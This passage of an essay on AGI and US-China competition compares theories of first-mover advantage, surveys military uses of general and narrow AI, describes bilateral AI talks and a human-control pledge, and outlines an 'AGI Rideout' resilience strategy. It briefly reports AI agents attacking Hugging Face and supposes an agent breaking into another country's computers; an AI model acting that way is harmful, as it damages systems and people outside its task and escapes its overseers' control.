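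It would be easier to tell which theory is right once AIs do most of the leading country's AI research. Aschenbrenner's theory predicts that the other country will then fall further and further behind, and that the leader will gain an enormous military advantage before most of its firms and military units have learned to use the new systems. Ding's theory predicts that military and economic strength will still depend on how many firms and military units have learned to use them.

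Events so far cannot show whether Ding or Aschenbrenner is right. American models have led since 2023 without giving the United States control over China, but Aschenbrenner expects a decisive lead only from superintelligence. Both men could also be right, Ding about a human-level AGI and Aschenbrenner about a superintelligence. If Aschenbrenner's theory is correct, a government that waited to find out might have no time left to respond.

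The political scientist James Fearon doubts the military part of Aschenbrenner's argument. In an essay in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), he argues that a country with huge economic and military advantages from AGI still could not safely invade another major nuclear power. The defender could use decoys, move its weapons at random, keep control systems off networks and prepare other ways of delivering a bomb. If Fearon is right, the United States could reach AGI years before China and still be unable to dominate it. Fearon is more worried that AGI would help individuals and small groups make biological or chemical weapons.

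### What armed forces use now

Armed forces already use both specialised and general models. Since 2017 the American military's Project Maven has used image-recognition programs to find vehicles, buildings and other objects in pictures from drones and satellites. In July 2025 the Pentagon awarded Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each, and that December it opened GenAI.mil, a service that gives its staff access to general models.

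The Pentagon's AI strategy of January 2026 includes work on both narrow and general AI. One of its seven leading projects looks for new ways to use AI in combat, including drone swarms, and another develops agents to help commanders with tasks from campaign planning to striking targets. Under the strategy, the armed forces should be able to use the newest models within 30 days of their public release. In February, *The Wall Street Journal* reported that the military had used Claude in the January operation that captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, but what Claude did in the operation is not publicly known.

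General models don't seem to be replacing specialised ones, because the two do different work. Some Ukrainian drones carry a small program that recognises a target and steers towards it after jamming has cut the link to the pilot. That program has to run on a cheap chip and react in a fraction of a second, whereas a leading language model needs a data centre and a connection to it. An officer who wants 300 intelligence reports summarised needs a language model. The summary may include what an image-recognition program found, so a better general model can make the specialised program more useful. Language models can now interpret pictures too and might take over some of the less urgent image analysis.

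Chinese forces are also interested in general models. Reuters reported in October 2025 that the state-owned arms maker Norinco had shown a military vehicle that used DeepSeek's model to carry out support tasks autonomously. It also reported that researchers at Xi'an Technological University claimed a system based on DeepSeek had assessed 10,000 battlefield situations in 48 seconds, which would take human planners 48 hours. That claim doesn't establish whether the assessments would be any good in a war. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American research institute, says in VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* that China's army wants AI to help it decide faster than its opponents. He worries that commanders under pressure will come to rely on a machine's recommendations.

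A RAND study suggests that specialised systems will remain important. *How Artificial Intelligence Could Reshape Four Essential Competitions in Future Warfare* (Burdette, 2026) argues that the American military should look for ways to use AI that rely on large numbers, deception, resistance to cyberattack, and freedom for junior commanders to act on a general order. The large numbers would probably be cheap drones, most of which would have room only for narrow programs. A country with slightly worse general models but many more drone factories could do well in the part of a war that depends on numbers.

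### Talks between the United States and China

In September 2026 the US and Chinese governments agreed to hold regular talks on the risks and benefits of AI and to set up a channel for warning each other about AI incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' statements. The White House called the talks the "Super Intelligence Dialogue" and the Chinese government called them the "AI Dialogue". President Trump uses "super intelligence" to mean AI in general, so both names describe the same subject. The first session had already taken place that month as part of trade negotiations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026).

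The incident channel might have been useful when AI agents attacked Hugging Face in July. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, the consultant Paul Triolo suggests that a government might use the channel if an AI agent broke into computers in the other country. A quick warning might stop the victim from blaming the other government. But Triolo points out that both governments would first have to make their own companies report serious incidents, then agree on which ones were serious enough to pass on.

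Trump and Xi Jinping met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. According to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), the American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said afterwards that they had agreed that no major military operation should begin without a human involved. VOA notes that no written statement from the meeting mentions the agreement. The Chinese account, in Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), mentions only Xi's more general call to keep AI under human control. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* adds that neither government has explained how anyone would check compliance, and that they still have to decide which operations count as major.

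If both countries kept an agreement to have a person approve any decision to start a war, an AGI actor would lose some of its advantage in speed. Its AGI could still run thousands of smaller cyber operations without waiting for approval. A rival also couldn't easily tell whether an officer had thought about an order or had just approved what the AGI recommended.

The talks have not ended the competition. Bessent said American laboratories must keep their lead because it is the best defence against dangerous Chinese models. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, told a panel that China is close enough to believe it can catch up, which makes cooperation harder.

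### Riding out the arrival of AGI

Frelinger and Mueller describe a strategy they call "AGI Rideout" for a state that cannot be sure of winning the race to AGI or of stopping it by agreement. They think the race is dangerous partly because so many people expect the first state with AGI to gain an overwhelming and lasting advantage. That expectation could lead a government to attack a rival's AI projects before they succeed.

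RAND ran an exercise in which participants advised the American government as China approached AGI. It reports that their views of the first-mover advantage affected how seriously they considered measures that might help American AI but make a crisis with China more dangerous. People in an exercise may take more risks than real officials would. Still, the result suggests that belief in Aschenbrenner's theory could cause a conflict even if the theory is wrong.

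Frelinger and Mueller draw on the Cold War, when submarines and protected missile silos meant that neither superpower had to launch its weapons early for fear of losing them all. Their strategy is to make the AI industry more resilient, so that an attacker has less to gain, and to develop ways of countering an opponent's AI-enabled weapons, which may change quickly. To become more resilient, companies could, for example, spread important work over several data centres and practise restoring it after an attack. Frelinger and Mueller aim to leave leaders with as many choices as possible, not to win the race or slow it down.

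Frelinger and Mueller would therefore let both countries continue their AI projects, unlike the writers who want to deter such projects by threatening sabotage. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* also rejects those threats and recommends mutual restraint, reassurance and resilience.

Jackson goes further and argues that resilience could help a country overtake the first one to build advanced AI. He expects AI accidents to become common, so a country's gain from AI will depend on how much is left after subtracting the damage they cause. Suppose the first country gains 10 units a year from AI and loses 3 to accidents, while a more careful rival starts seven months later, also gains 10, and loses only 2. The rival's total net gain would match the first country's four years and eight months after the first country started. If the first country gained enough more from AI than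 the rival, or if its benefits grew faster, the rival might never catch up.

A state with only narrow AI could copy the first part of Rideout, since backup generators, spare data centres and emergency drills do not require an AGI. The second part would be much harder, because an AGI could help its owner change weapons faster than people with narrow tools could find countermeasures. China, whose general models are a few months behind, would be far better able to attempt the second part than a state with only narrow AI. But against a superintelligence that improved as quickly as Aschenbrenner expects, even if a country were only seven months behind, each countermeasure might be out of date before its factories could produce it.
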